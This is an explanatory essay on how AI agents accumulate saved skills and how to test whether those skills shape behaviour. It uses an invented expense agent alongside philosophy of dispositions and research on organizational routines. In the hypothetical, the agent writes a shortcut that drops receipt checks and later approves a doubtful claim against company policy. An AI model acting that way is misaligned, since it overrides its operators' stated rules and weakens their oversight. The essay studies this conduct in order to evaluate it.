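# Do an AI agent's accumulated skills govern its behaviour?

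## How an AI agent accumulates skills

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task step by step. The model reads the situation, takes an action such as opening a file or sending a message, looks at the result, and repeats this until the task is complete. Training sets the model's numerical weights, and in most agents those weights do not change as the agent works. Many agents still change with use because they can write down how they did a task and consult the text next time. Developers call such a saved procedure a skill.

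Once an agent has dozens of skills, it is no longer obvious whether its behaviour is determined by the model, the instructions people have given it, or the procedures it has since accumulated. Researchers who study firms and public offices have faced a similar question for decades, because an organization's working habits can outlast the staff who began them and gradually depart from its written rules.

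### The parts of an agent

In an invented example, a company lets an agent process its staff's expense claims. The agent runs on a general-purpose language model that the company rents from an AI developer, and nobody trained the model on this company's claims. The agent's stated instructions are everything that people have told it to do. The standing instructions are in the system prompt, a text that the model receives at the start of every session. They include the company's written policy that any item above €50 needs an itemised receipt and that doubtful claims go to the finance office.

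The agent also has tools that let it read the claims portal, look up company-card statements, send emails and approve a payment. Its memory holds facts from earlier sessions, for instance that the Lyon office closes its books on the 25th. Its skill library holds procedures, but it is empty on the first day.

Commercial products divide agents up in much the same way. *Define your agent*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, lists the model, the system prompt, the tools, connections to outside services and the skills as the things that "shape how Claude behaves". A customer can replace any of these for a single session without changing the stored agent, so one can ask what the agent would have done with a different model or without its skills.

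### One skill, from task to reuse

In its first weeks, the expense agent follows the policy exactly. A sales representative claims €140 for a client dinner and attaches a card statement, which shows the amount but not what the representative bought. The agent asks for the itemised receipt, but the representative has lost it. After four days and several emails, the sales manager, who knew about the dinner, approves the claim anyway. The same thing happens with eleven more claims from the same team, all of them honest.

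The agent now has a long record of messages, tool calls and results. A review step, often the same model working under a different prompt, goes through the record and condenses it into a short file:

```
name: quick-approve-meals-travel
description: Use for meal and travel claims under €200.

Procedure
1. Look up the card statement for the date of the claim.
2. If the amounts match, approve the claim.

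Pitfalls
Do not ask for an itemised receipt. Asking takes days,
and the manager approves anyway.
```

Nobody told the agent to stop asking for receipts. It inferred this shortcut from how the claims turned out. The inference was reasonable because a manager who knew about the dinners was looking at each claim, but the file leaves that out too.

Designers want skill files to leave out the incident behind each lesson. Nous Research writes in *Skills System*, the documentation for its agent Hermes, that a skill should hold "lessons, not logs", meaning a general rule with one clause of explanation and no dates, quoted chat or account of the incident. This keeps files short and widely usable, but a later reader, human or model, can't tell from the file how narrow a range of cases the rule came from.

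Some systems check a skill after it is written and before saving it. The check may be a software test, a trial run or a second model acting as judge. For the shortcut, a natural check would be whether claims handled this way go through. They do, so the system adds the file to the library.

When another claim arrives weeks later, the agent reads only part of its skill library, because the whole library would fill the model's limited context window. According to Anthropic, a Claude agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill, which the software places in the system prompt. When a description seems to fit the task, the model loads the full skill file, then any files it refers to that are also needed. The one-line description therefore largely determines when a skill is used. If it is too narrow, the agent never opens the file, and if it is too broad, the agent loads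 the procedure in cases its author never saw.

Once loaded, the shortcut is more text in the model's input, alongside the expenses policy and the claim. The model usually follows it.

### A definition, and the agent as a policy

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, define a skill as a triple:

S = (M, R, C)

M is the main instruction document. R is a set of supporting resources, such as reference texts, templates or scripts. C specifies when the agent should retrieve and apply the skill. In the shortcut, M is the procedure with its pitfalls, R is empty, and C is the description line. The review step wrote C as well as M, and its C covers every employee even though all twelve claims came from one sales team.

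R affects how strictly a skill controls the agent's behaviour. The review step could have put a script in R that compares the two amounts and approves the claim if they match. A computer runs such a script the same way every time, whereas M is prose, which the model has to interpret and might disregard.

One can then write the whole agent as a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation:

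a ~ π( · | h, I, T, F, Lₙ ; θ)

Here a is the next action and h is everything that has happened so far in the present task. I stands for the stated instructions, T for the tools, F for remembered facts, Lₙ for the skill library after n tasks, and θ for the model's weights. Treating the library as part of the agent's state follows Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of skill libraries that change over time. Li describes the change with a second rule, here in slightly altered notation:

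Lₙ₊₁ = U(Lₙ, τₙ, rₙ)

The trigger τ is the event that starts an update, such as the end of a task, a failure or a timer. The signal r is the evidence that guides the update, such as a reward, a written critique or a user's reaction. The update U may add a skill or refine, merge, split or remove old ones.

θ carries no subscript n. If the instructions and tools stay put as well, then any systematic difference between how the agent treats a claim in January and how it would treat the identical claim in June has to come through F or L. This is the simplest reason to take the library seriously as an influence on behaviour. It doesn't settle how the credit or blame divides, though. The weights determine how the model reads the shortcut, and where the same model runs the update, they also shaped what the shortcut contains.

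### Facts, tools and trained abilities

Li counts six things that researchers call a "skill". A saved skill is distinct from three related things.

A skill describes how to do something, whereas a remembered fact describes how things are. Nous Research's user guide *Working with Skills* gives a rule of thumb that what belongs on a sticky note is memory and what belongs in a reference document is a skill. Hermes loads memory into every session but loads a skill's full text only when it seems relevant. Memory can also hold procedures that nobody has labelled as skills. Anthropic offers a process it calls dreaming, in which a model goes through past sessions and reorganizes the agent's memory, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) lists "workflows that agents converge on" among the patterns this process picks up.

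A tool gives an agent the ability to do something, but not the know-how. The approve button in the claims portal, for example, comes with no guidance on when to press it. Li distinguishes tools from skills by their history rather than their form. The same small program is a tool if an outsider supplies and maintains it, and a skill if the agent wrote it and revises it based on experience.

Developers can also train a skill into the model's weights. People can't open and read such a skill, can change it only through more training, and can't move it to an incompatible model. The shortcut, by contrast, is a file that anyone at the company could open, edit or delete at any time.

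### From Voyager to the agents of late 2026

Accounts of how agents accumulate skills usually start with Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager turned its successful runs into small programs that it could call again later. According to Zhou and colleagues, this made it the standard example of an agent that selects from its own experience. Research paused in 2024, then grew quickly. Li's survey, which covers work up to the end of May 2026, includes two papers from 2023, none from 2024, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

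Products have largely moved from storing skills as programs to writing them in prose. Several share an open format, Agent Skills, in which a skill is a folder of instructions and any supporting scripts or reference material. The main file is called SKILL.md. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* documents the same standard and the same staged loading for Codex, its coding agent. Google's managed agents also use skills, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview*. A common format makes skills portable, but Griffiths (2026), in *Build once, run on any agent*, points out to users of GitHub's Copilot that the files can move between agents while tools and permissions stay with the host. If the company copied its shortcut to an agent with authority over larger payments, the same text would have different consequences.

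People still write many skills by hand, but some skills come from observing people at work. *Work2Skill* (Liao, 2026) turned recordings of people's desktop work, including screen, mouse and keyboard data, into skills. These skills raised four models' average scores on one set of computer tasks by roughly 5 to 11 points compared with using no skills.

The route that matters most here is learning from the agent's own experience, which has now been applied to office work. In *Teaching Agents to Teach Themselves*, a student project at MIT with Microsoft, Kang and Mikolajczyk (2026) had an agent attempt each support ticket five times, then labelled the logged runs and extracted skills from them. They report that this nearly doubled the agent's success on the hardest tickets. Unlabelled runs helped least, so it mattered that good attempts were sorted from bad before the skills were extracted.

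Products vary widely in how much of this process a person sees. Hermes is one of the more permissive. Its system prompt includes an instruction to record any non-trivial workflow, and Nous Research lists three typical occasions: the agent has worked out a procedure worth repeating, it has found a way past errors and dead ends, or a user has corrected it. By default, the agent writes, changes and deletes skills without approval, but an owner can choose to require it.

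A background review also runs about every ten turns, according to Nous Research's *Curator*, and can rewrite any skill it learns from, including ones that a person wrote or downloaded. A separate maintenance process counts how often the agent uses each skill and archives those no longer in use. Hermes logs every change, and a user can reverse changes individually. Still, an owner may find months later that the agent has been working from an edited version of a skill they wrote.

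Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, updates its skills more sparingly. It has a built-in command for checking that a program works. If no recipe exists for building and launching the program, the agent records what worked in a SKILL.md file, so that later runs and other agents follow the same steps. Anthropic first had the agent add anything it learned during a run, but this caused frequent conflicts between versions of the file. The agent now edits the recipe only when following it has made a run go wrong, so a procedure that causes no visible failure stays unchanged. The software's own instructions can also reinforce the procedure. Anthropic notes that if such a checking skill exists when a session starts, Claude Code tells the model to run it before each commit (each saved batch of code changes), except for changes to documentation or tests.

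Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* describes how the software company Warp keeps a person involved in updating an agent's main skill. A second skill runs on a schedule, compares the agent's suggestions with how people responded, and proposes a small edit to the main skill. The edit can then go through the same review as a change to the code.

Most people probably don't keep their skill files up to date. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, collected 18,463 skills from a public registry and 23,199 from working software projects, and traced 3,709 cases in which a project had taken a skill from the registry. In 70 percent of those cases, the copy was almost word for word, and developers never modified 53 percent of the reused skills after adopting them. People chose to install these skills, so the figures don't necessarily apply to files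 an agent writes for itself. Gao and colleagues also point out that a person can notice that a manual is outdated and work around the problem, whereas an agent may simply follow it. That concern applies to both kinds of file.

In June, an employee in another department of the company claims €180 for a dinner. The card statement matches the amount, but there is no itemised receipt, the date is a Sunday, and a colleague has already claimed for the same restaurant on the same evening. Under the written policy, the finance office should handle this claim. Instead, the agent finds and loads a skill whose description fits, compares the claim with the card statement, and approves the payment.

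The agent approved the doubtful claim even though the policy was in the model's context the whole time. The cause could be the model, its instructions or the shortcut. The model may be lenient about receipts, in which case it would have approved the claim even with an empty skill library. The instructions may be at fault, since they never made clear what counts as doubtful. Or the agent might have sent the claim to finance if it had never saved the shortcut in the spring.

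## What it means for a disposition to lie in an agent's skills

A single approved dinner is weak evidence of what the agent tends to do, because language models usually choose their actions partly at random. The agent might have sent an identical claim to finance the next day. Anyone who blames the model, the instructions or the shortcut for the €180 payment is making a claim about what the agent tends to do and which of its parts that tendency depends on. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition, and have long argued about what it takes to have one.

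### When a disposition shows and when it doesn't

A disposition has a stimulus condition, meaning the circumstances that trigger it, and a manifestation, meaning what then happens. Sugar is soluble because it dissolves when placed in water. Everyday words for dispositions often leave both parts vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that it is hard to say whether fragility covers splintering as well as shattering, or whether twisting counts as a trigger as well as striking.

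"Lax about receipts" is just as vague. It could mean that the agent approves a meal claim without an itemised receipt when the amount matches the card statement, or that it does so even when there are signs of a duplicate. The twelve honest claims in the spring could only have triggered the milder tendency, and an agent with that tendency might still not approve a suspicious claim for a Sunday dinner.

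An object can have a disposition that it never shows. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), observed that glass may be brittle even if it never shatters, because "brittle" means that it would shatter if something struck it. Similarly, the expense agent may have been disposed to handle suspicious dinner claims in a particular way for weeks before anyone submitted one.

This suggests that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. Most philosophers now think this simple definition fails as it stands, and the counterexamples all have practical counterparts in software.

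A packed glass seems as fragile as an unpacked one, but the packing masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking when someone drops the box. The claims portal could mask the agent's disposition in the same way if it blocked every payment above €150 that had no receipt attached. The agent would try to pay the €180 claim and fail, and the accounts would look clean. If the company later moved to a portal without that check, the payments would go through, although the agent had not changed. Some philosophers prefer to say that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. Either description works for an agent, as long as it is clear whether the test conditions include the portal's check.

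A disposition can also vanish when it is tested. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) imagined a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it, so the glass is fragile only until it is struck. A company can unintentionally produce the same effect if its testers start every session from a clean installation with an empty skill library. The agent then lacks the shortcut during tests but has it when it handles real claims.

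The opposite error is also possible, because something can behave as though it had a disposition it lacks. In another of Lewis's examples, a person who hates styrofoam hears someone strike a styrofoam dish and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck, but it isn't fragile. Likewise, a finance director who has seen a paper receipt might tell the agent to pay a claim. Someone who saw only the list of payments could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent had used the shortcut.

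Since the agent's actions vary from run to run, it makes more sense to ask how often it would do something than whether it would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that fits this well: a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible C-cases. One thing can then be more disposed to M than another. For an agent with fixed instructions, tools and remembered facts, the proportion is

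r(θ, L) = Σ w(c) · P(M | c, L ; θ)

where θ and L are the weights and the library as before, c runs over the possible cases, and w(c) is the weight given to each case, with the weights adding up to one.

Critics of the proposal object that nobody knows how to choose the weights. Evaluators of agents have the same problem when they choose test cases, and a harm rate means little without a description of the cases behind it. Suppose an agent wrongly pays 60 percent of suspicious claims and never mishandles an ordinary one. It does harm in 30 percent of runs on a test set where half the claims are suspicious, but in only 1.2 percent of cases in an inbox where one claim in fifty is suspicious.

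### Habits, routines and the builder who puts down his tools

Ryle used "skill" for something a person has, such as marksmanship, and insisted that "a skill is not an act". One bull's-eye doesn't settle whether a soldier can shoot. Spectators also need to know how the soldier shoots when the wind picks up, the range changes or the target moves, and whether the soldier improves after a bad shot. Likewise, the June payment could be a fluke or the exercise of a settled tendency.

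He also distinguished simple dispositions, which produce nearly the same behaviour each time, from those that can be expressed in countless ways. A smoker's habit produces one kind of action, smoking. Jane Austen had to put the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* through many situations to convey her particular kind of pride, because no standard action expresses it. "Approves card-matched meals under €200" is a simple disposition, like the smoker's. "Puts speed ahead of checking" would be more like pride, and people usually worry about this sort of disposition in an AI agent.

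Other writers use "habit" more broadly than Ryle did. Dewey's *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) defines the essence of habit as "an acquired predisposition to ways or modes of response". Someone can have a habit without currently acting on it, and repeated behaviour may establish a habit but is not itself the habit.

Hodgson (2004), in *The Concept of a Routine*, extends this idea to organizations. He treats routines as the group equivalent of individual habits, and defines a routine as a stored capacity for behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. He was correcting a confusion in the field's founding text. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, the economists who made routines central to the study of how firms evolve, had compared a routine to a computer program but had also used the word for a repetitive pattern of activity. Hodgson objects that a program is different from its output, so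 one word can't usefully mean both.

His example is a firm where everyone works from nine to five. The activity stops at five o'clock, but the firm's routines persist overnight as capacities, provided that the same people are still able and disposed to work together in the same setting.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle argues against the Megarian school of philosophers, who held that a thing can act only while it is acting. On their view, he replied, a man who put down his tools would no longer be a builder. He would have lost his skill, and it would be hard to explain how he got it back by picking the tools up again.

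An expense agent between sessions is a clearer case of inactivity than a firm that has closed for the day, since the agent's model may not be running at all. Any dispositions the agent has then must depend on its weights, instructions and files, which are all that remain.

Hodgson also concludes that a lasting routine need not produce predictable results. A firm that always adds 20 percent to its unit costs will charge erratic prices if its costs are erratic. Similarly, the approvals in an agent's logs might swing from month to month under an unchanged procedure because the mix of claims has changed.

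Not everyone who studies routines accepts Hodgson's definition. In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues describe a research tradition that treats routines as patterns of action that people create and alter as they work. Field studies in this tradition found more variety in how people perform a routine than earlier theories had allowed for. Hodgson's definition is more convenient for asking where a disposition lies, because one can only remove or replace something that exists between performances. The field studies are still a good reason not to infer what an agent does from its skill files alone.

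### What depends on what

The causal basis of a disposition, as Lewis uses the term, is the property that would combine with a stimulus to produce the response. For a glass's fragility, this might be some feature of its molecular structure. For the expense agent, the obvious candidate is the line in the shortcut that rules out asking for an itemised receipt.

The shortcut is a line of text in a file, and it leads to approvals only when a model acts on it. Its power to produce them is like a key's power to open a particular front door, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Sydney Shoemaker. If someone changes the lock, the key no longer opens that door, although the key itself hasn't changed. Similarly, a new model could change what the shortcut leads to, even if nobody edits the text.

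Lewis also considers a disposition that involves two things. A certain disc would look yellow to him if he came near it. We can say that the disc is disposed to cause the sensation, that Lewis is disposed to have it, or that the two have a joint disposition. He thinks the choice makes no difference in ordinary cases. It makes a practical difference for an agent, because an engineer can replace the model and keep the skill library, or replace the library and keep the model.

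So "the behaviour comes from the skills" can mean several things, and people who agree with the sentence may disagree about the facts.

The weakest claim is that skills contribute to dispositions, meaning that for a given model, some tendency is stronger or weaker with the library than without it. Formally, r(θ, L) differs from r(θ, ∅), where ∅ is an empty library. This is close to trivial for the behaviour a skill is meant to change, since hardly anyone would save skills that made no difference, but it becomes interesting for tendencies that nobody intended.

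A stronger claim is that skills prevail, meaning that the agent usually follows a skill even when it conflicts with the stated instructions or with what the model would do by default. Skills could contribute to behaviour without prevailing. The agent might use a skill only to fill gaps, such as choosing between two permitted forms, and follow the written policy whenever it covers the case.

The strongest claim is that skills constitute the dispositions, so that another capable model with the same library would behave the same way. r(θ, L) would then be nearly equal for every such model. That alone wouldn't prove the claim, because two models might behave alike due to similar training even if the library had no effect. The behaviour must also change when the library does. Skills can prevail in one model without constituting the disposition. For example, one model might regularly put the shortcut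 above the written policy while another, given the same two texts, sends the claim to finance.

A well-known idea in the philosophy of mind is weaker than this strongest claim. Its proponents hold that tools and other outside props can be "partial bearers" of a person's thoughts, motivations and memories when they are well enough integrated into how that person functions, as Alfano and Skorburg put it in *The Embedded and Extended Character Hypotheses*. A skill library could plausibly be such a prop, but it would then bear only part of a disposition, whereas the strongest claim leaves no part to the rest of the agent.

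### The argument, premise by premise

The case for thinking that accumulated skills govern an agent's behaviour can take the following form.

1. The agent consults its saved skills in most of its work.
2. When it consults a skill, it follows it.
3. Skills persist after the circumstances that produced them have gone.
4. Skills carry tendencies beyond the tasks that they describe.

Therefore the agent's accumulated skills largely decide how it behaves.

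Premise 1 is the easiest to check. It is false if the logs show that the agent rarely opens skill files, or that it opens them mainly for chores and makes consequential decisions without them. Counting opened files could mislead in either direction. An agent might load a date-formatting skill on every task, which would make the premise true but unimportant. The one-line skill descriptions are also in the system prompt whether or not the agent opens the files, so a description could influence a task even if the log records no skill being opened.

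Following a skill is harder to establish, because the agent might have acted the same way without it. If a file advises comparing two amounts and the agent compares them, the file may not be the reason. A better check is to edit the file, for example by lowering the shortcut's limit from €200 to €100, and see whether the agent starts asking for receipts at €120. Premise 2 fails if the agent's actions stay the same after edits like this, or if it often opens a skill and then does something else. The premise is more likely to hold where the skill contains a script, which leaves less to the model's interpretation.

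Premise 3 requires the behaviour to persist, not just the skill file. Gao and colleagues found that developers left many adopted skills unmodified, but a skill can go unmodified because nobody uses it. It would count against persistence if the agent corrected a skill soon after it led to a bad result, or if the model stopped following an old file once the conversation contained newer evidence against it.

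Without premise 4, the argument shows only that a skill for meal claims decides how the agent handles meal claims, which is what skills are for. The premise is false if the agent behaves the same on neighbouring tasks with and without the library. Staged loading makes the premise less likely to hold because it keeps most files out of unrelated tasks. A tendency could still spread through an overly broad description or through the reasons given in a file. For example, after reading that asking for receipts takes days and that the manager approves anyway, a model might become less likely to query a supplier's invoice later in the same session.

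An agent can also acquire a general disposition without any single skill affecting behaviour outside its own task. Suppose the library holds forty skills, each for a different kind of office work, and thirty of them omit a confirmation step because it usually proved unnecessary. Each skill applies only to its own task, yet the agent now tends to skip confirmations across its work. Many narrow dispositions like the smoker's can add up to something like the pride of Austen's heroine. In this case, Premise 4 as stated would be false, but a version of the conclusion might still be true.

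The premises also have to hold to a high degree, because their effects multiply. If the agent consults a skill in 80 percent of tasks and follows it in 70 percent of those, skills guide 56 percent of its tasks. If the model would have acted the same way without the skill in three quarters of those, the library changes the agent's behaviour in only 14 percent of tasks. An agent can therefore use its library constantly and behave differently in only a few tasks as a result, although those might be the tasks that matter most.

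Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish that skills constitute the agent's dispositions. The model consults the skills and follows them, and a different model might do less of either. Ryle gives a deeper reason for doubt in his attack on the idea that acting intelligently always means first considering a rule and then carrying it out. He wrote that a soldier doesn't become a shrewd general just by endorsing Clausewitz's strategic principles. Something still has to pick out the one rule that fits from the thousands that don't, and then apply it to a situation whose details no general rule can cover. If that took a further rule, applying it would take another, and so on without end.

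A developer who adds a skill for choosing skills runs into the same regress, since the model still has to know when and how to use that skill. The regress shows that a skill library can't determine an agent's behaviour on its own, but it leaves open whether different models would apply the same library differently. Two capable models might well read "approve if the amounts match" the same way, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

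### Four tests of locus

The locus of a disposition is the part of the agent that the disposition depends on. We can't observe this dependence directly, so we find it by changing one part of the agent and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

The most direct test is a paired control, in which an evaluator runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without its library. If the agent pays far fewer suspicious claims without the library, the payments depended on it, at least for that model. If nothing changes, the library may still have mattered. Lewis describes a glass that has one basis for its fragility and would acquire a second the moment it lost the first. Similarly, an agent that lost its library might keep paying the claims because its memory contained a note that managers always approve meals, or because a background review rebuilt the deleted skill from old logs. The evaluator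 therefore has to stop such reviews and check the memory. The library also takes up space in the prompt, so a further run with harmless text of the same length in its place helps to separate the effect of the skills' content from the effect of their length.

Exchange replaces either the model or the skill library and keeps the other. Giving the expense agent's library to a second model tests whether that model then behaves the same way, and giving the original model another library tests whether its behaviour persists without the original files. Organizations go through a rough version of this when staff are replaced, as at a summer camp that reopens every year with new counsellors. Hodgson notes that a recruit may first have to learn the habits that keep a routine going. A newly installed model can read the whole library in its first session, but it already has habits from training. The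 test is fair only if both models can carry out the procedures. A weak model that can't open the claims portal will make no wrongful payments, but that doesn't show whether it would require receipts.

Only a conflict test bears directly on whether skills prevail. The evaluator sets up a case where the skill favours one action and the instructions favour another, and counts how often the agent takes each. The expenses policy and the shortcut already conflict over itemised receipts. But an agent that follows the shortcut may not be putting skills above instructions, because the shortcut is more specific than the policy and the model might reasonably take it as a record of how the company applies its own rule. To rule this out, the evaluator can make the policy equally specific, or reverse the roles by pairing a cautious skill with an instruction to approve quickly. To test a skill against the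 model's defaults, the evaluator must first find out what the model does with no skill or instruction on the point.

A persistence test changes an agent's circumstances without altering the agent itself. For example, if the manager who knew about the dinners leaves and the company tells the agent, the test measures how many claims it takes before the agent asks for a receipt again. Hodgson retells a story about motorized artillery crews in the Second World War who paused for three seconds just before firing. A time-and-motion expert watching film of them couldn't explain the pause until an old soldier remembered that somebody once had to hold the horses. The pause had outlasted its purpose and, apparently, the knowledge of that purpose. An evaluator who finds something similar in an agent should combine the persistence test with removal, because a persistent tendency may come from the model's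 weights just as easily as from the agent's files.

### Two models and one library

An invented result shows what these tests can and can't establish. An evaluator runs two models, A and B, on the same tasks, each with and without the same library. The figures are the percentage of runs in which the agent does harm, for instance by paying a claim it should have sent to finance.

| | Without the library | With the library |
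|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% |
| Model B | 2% | 4% |

With the library, model A has a harmful-run rate of 30 percent. Most of that harm requires both the model and the library, so it cannot be divided into a separate share for each. Removing the library lowers the rate to 2 percent, which prevents 93 percent of the harmful runs. Keeping the library but replacing model A with model B lowers the rate to 4 percent, which prevents 87 percent. These reductions add up to 180 percent because both include the harm that requires model A and the library together.

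The library adds 28 points for model A but only 2 for model B. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the 26-point difference comes from the combination of library and model. If the library had also added 28 points for model B, taking it from 10 percent to 38, we could simply call those 28 points the library's effect.

The library's effect differs between the two models on any scale that preserves the order of the rates, because both models start at exactly 2 percent and end at different rates. In ratios, for example, the library multiplies the harm rate by 15 for model A and by 2 for model B.

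One could still insist on a single number by adopting a rule for dividing the credit. Model B without the library starts at 2 percent. Adding the library first adds 2 points, and switching to model A then adds 26. Switching first adds nothing, and the library then adds 28. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each change's contribution over the two orders, giving the library 15 points and the model 13.

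The library's share depends on which model the evaluator compares with model A. If the evaluator had used a model C that does harm in 2 percent of runs without the library and 30 percent with it, the same rule would give the library all 28 points. With a model D that stays at 2 percent with or without the library, the library would get 14. Model A and its library are the same in all these cases, so the share can't be a fact about that agent alone.

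Dewey would probably not have found this strange. He wrote that breathing depends on the air as much as on the lungs, and that we would laugh at a stoneworker who claimed that his art was "cooped up within himself" and owed nothing to his tools. He thought honesty, courage and malice also depend on a person's surroundings, although people tend to treat them as private possessions.

In the invented figures, the library contributes to harm with model A, and also with model B if the small difference between 2 and 4 percent is real. The evaluator would need about 1,100 runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with a conventional statistical test, but only a few dozen to tell 2 percent from 30. The claim that the library constitutes the harmful disposition fails, because two models with the same files differ by 26 points.

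Even for model A, we can't tell from the table whether the skills prevail, because that depends on how many of the runs contained a conflict. If the library and the policy conflicted in 40 of every 100 runs, and all 28 extra harmful runs came from those, then the library led model A to break the policy in 70 percent of the conflicts. If they conflicted in every run, the figure would be 28 percent.

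The company can still act on the result. Dewey complained that society blames the criminal while the criminal blames bad surroundings. He thought each accusation was right but too sweeping, and that the useful question was which conditions someone could still change. If the company deletes the library, it prevents 28 harmful runs in every hundred, and then replacing model A with model B prevents no more. If it replaces the model first, it prevents 26, and then deleting the library prevents another 2. The company may therefore prefer to replace the model if the library also makes the agent good at its job.

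## How organizations keep knowledge in routines

Putting a new model under an old skill library is like replacing an organization's whole staff in one day instead of over years. Even as newcomers replace the staff who leave, an office goes on settling claims in much the same way. Nelson and Winter, the economists whose double use of "routine" Hodgson criticized, offered an explanation for this continuity in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that organizations "remember by doing", meaning that a firm stores most of its working knowledge in its routines and keeps that knowledge by using it.

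If an insurance office that settles flood claims most weeks went ten years without one, the people who knew which photographs to ask for first would be out of practice or gone. On Nelson and Winter's account, the office would have forgotten much of how to settle a flood claim, even though it still had all its documents, including the flood manual.

Nelson and Winter modelled the routine on individual skill, which they defined as "a capability for a smooth sequence of coordinated behavior" (quoted in Abel, Felin and Foss, 2007, *Building Micro-foundations for the Routines, Capabilities, and Performance Links*). A practised cyclist doesn't choose each shift of weight and couldn't describe most of them. Nelson and Winter took this idea of tacit knowledge, know-how that its owner can't fully put into words, from the philosopher Michael Polanyi and extended it to groups.

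People in a group need to know how their jobs fit together. A cook, for example, has to know that when the waiter clears the starters, it is time to put the fish on. Because each person's knowledge is useful only in combination with what the others do, Nelson and Winter denied that an organization's memory is just the sum of its members' memories, though they didn't think it existed independently of the members either. In *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter point out that people influence tacit knowledge whenever they apply it, so a routine can gradually change as they carry it out.

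Unlike a routine, a skill file stays the same even if no agent opens it for a year. But an agent with fixed weights can do a task a thousand times and retain nothing unless some process writes something down. When the model is replaced, anything it did well without written instructions may be lost.

### A card game for two

Routines are hard to study in a working firm because nobody records how they began. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, got around this by having pairs of strangers develop one in a laboratory. Their game, now usually called Target the Two, uses only six cards, the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and of clubs. This is one of the deals:

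| Place | Card | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3♣ | Both players |
| Up | 2♣ | Both players |
| Colorkeeper's hand | 2♥ | Colorkeeper |
| Numberkeeper's hand | 4♣ | Numberkeeper |
| Face down | 4♥ | Neither |
| Face down | 3♥ | Neither |

The pair has to get the 2♥ onto the target. The players take turns, Colorkeeper first, and on each turn a player either passes or swaps the card in hand for one on the board. Colorkeeper may swap with the target only if the colour there stays the same, and Numberkeeper only if the number does. The players can't talk. The experimenters pay the pair jointly and reward them for finishing quickly and in few moves, so neither player gains by working against the other.

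Neither player can finish alone from this deal, because the 2♥ and the 3♣ differ in both colour and number. One solution takes four moves. Colorkeeper swaps the 2♥ for the 2♣ in the Up position, and Numberkeeper picks up the 2♥ from there. Colorkeeper then puts the 2♣ on the 3♣, since both are clubs, and Numberkeeper puts the 2♥ on the 2♣, since both are twos.

Another solution takes five moves and reverses the roles. Colorkeeper holds on to the 2♥ and passes while Numberkeeper finds the 3♥ among the hidden cards and puts it on the target. Colorkeeper then finishes with the 2♥.

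There are 720 ways to arrange six cards in six places, and in 600 of them the 2♥ isn't already on the target, so players are unlikely to learn the game by memorizing an answer to every deal.

Once the pairs had practised, Cohen and Bacdayan changed the task. The players exchanged roles, and the goal became the 2♣ instead of the 2♥, according to Wollersheim and Heimeriks (2016), who reused the procedure in *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*. Four measures indicated how far a pair had developed a routine: reliability, speed, whether the pair repeated the same sequences of moves, and whether it occasionally played a worse sequence than it could have.

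The last of these matters most for the question of memory, because speed, reliability and repetition could all come from two people who work out the best move each time and get quicker at it. But a pair that plays a familiar sequence when a shorter one would do is probably not working out each move. Cohen and Bacdayan found that their pairs developed patterns with the main features of organizational routines, and concluded that each player stored part of the pattern in procedural memory.

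Procedural memory is memory for how to do things, while declarative memory is memory for facts and events. Psychologists separate the two partly because some patients with brain injuries lose one and keep the other. *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action* (Cohen, 2012) lists the properties that procedural memory shares with organizational routines: it works fast and with little attention, decays slowly, is hard to put into words, and sometimes responds to a situation that only looks like a familiar one. In a card game, experienced players got their next card ready while waiting for a move they knew their partner was about to make.

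The change of goal is well suited to this inference because making the 2♣ the goal only exchanges the suits, so every old solution has a mirror image. Players who knew the game's structure as a set of facts could have relabelled the cards, and each had already watched a partner play their new role. A practised response to seeing the 2♥ is harder to adapt.

Still, the evidence comes from what players did, and people can also apply an explicit rule quickly and in the wrong place. Massimo Egidi, an economist who repeated the experiment, acknowledged that its design couldn't show whether players were aware of the rules they used.

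### What the players stored

Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, had 32 pairs play the same 40 deals in the same order. They played the seventh deal, shown in the table above, in 17 different ways. Five pairs found the four-move solution, six used the five-move one, and one made twenty moves without finishing.

Most pairs varied their route from a club to the 2♥, which they would not have done if a routine were a fixed joint sequence. They went through the 2♣ about half the time and through the 3♥ or 4♥ the other half, depending on the cards in view. When Colorkeeper began with the 2♣ in hand and no other useful card was showing, 95 percent of pairs went through the 2♣. When Colorkeeper began with the 2♥ instead, 80 percent went through the 3♥ or 4♥. The few pairs who always took the same route made more mistakes.

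Egidi concluded that each player remembers a small set of personal rules of the form "if this card is here, do that", rather than a joint sequence, and that the sequence emerges as the two players follow their own rules. Some of these rules were poor. A Colorkeeper who held the card that Numberkeeper needed should have put it in the Up position, where Numberkeeper could take it, but 97 percent of pairs searched for Colorkeeper's own card instead. Players were slow to learn to help their partners this way.

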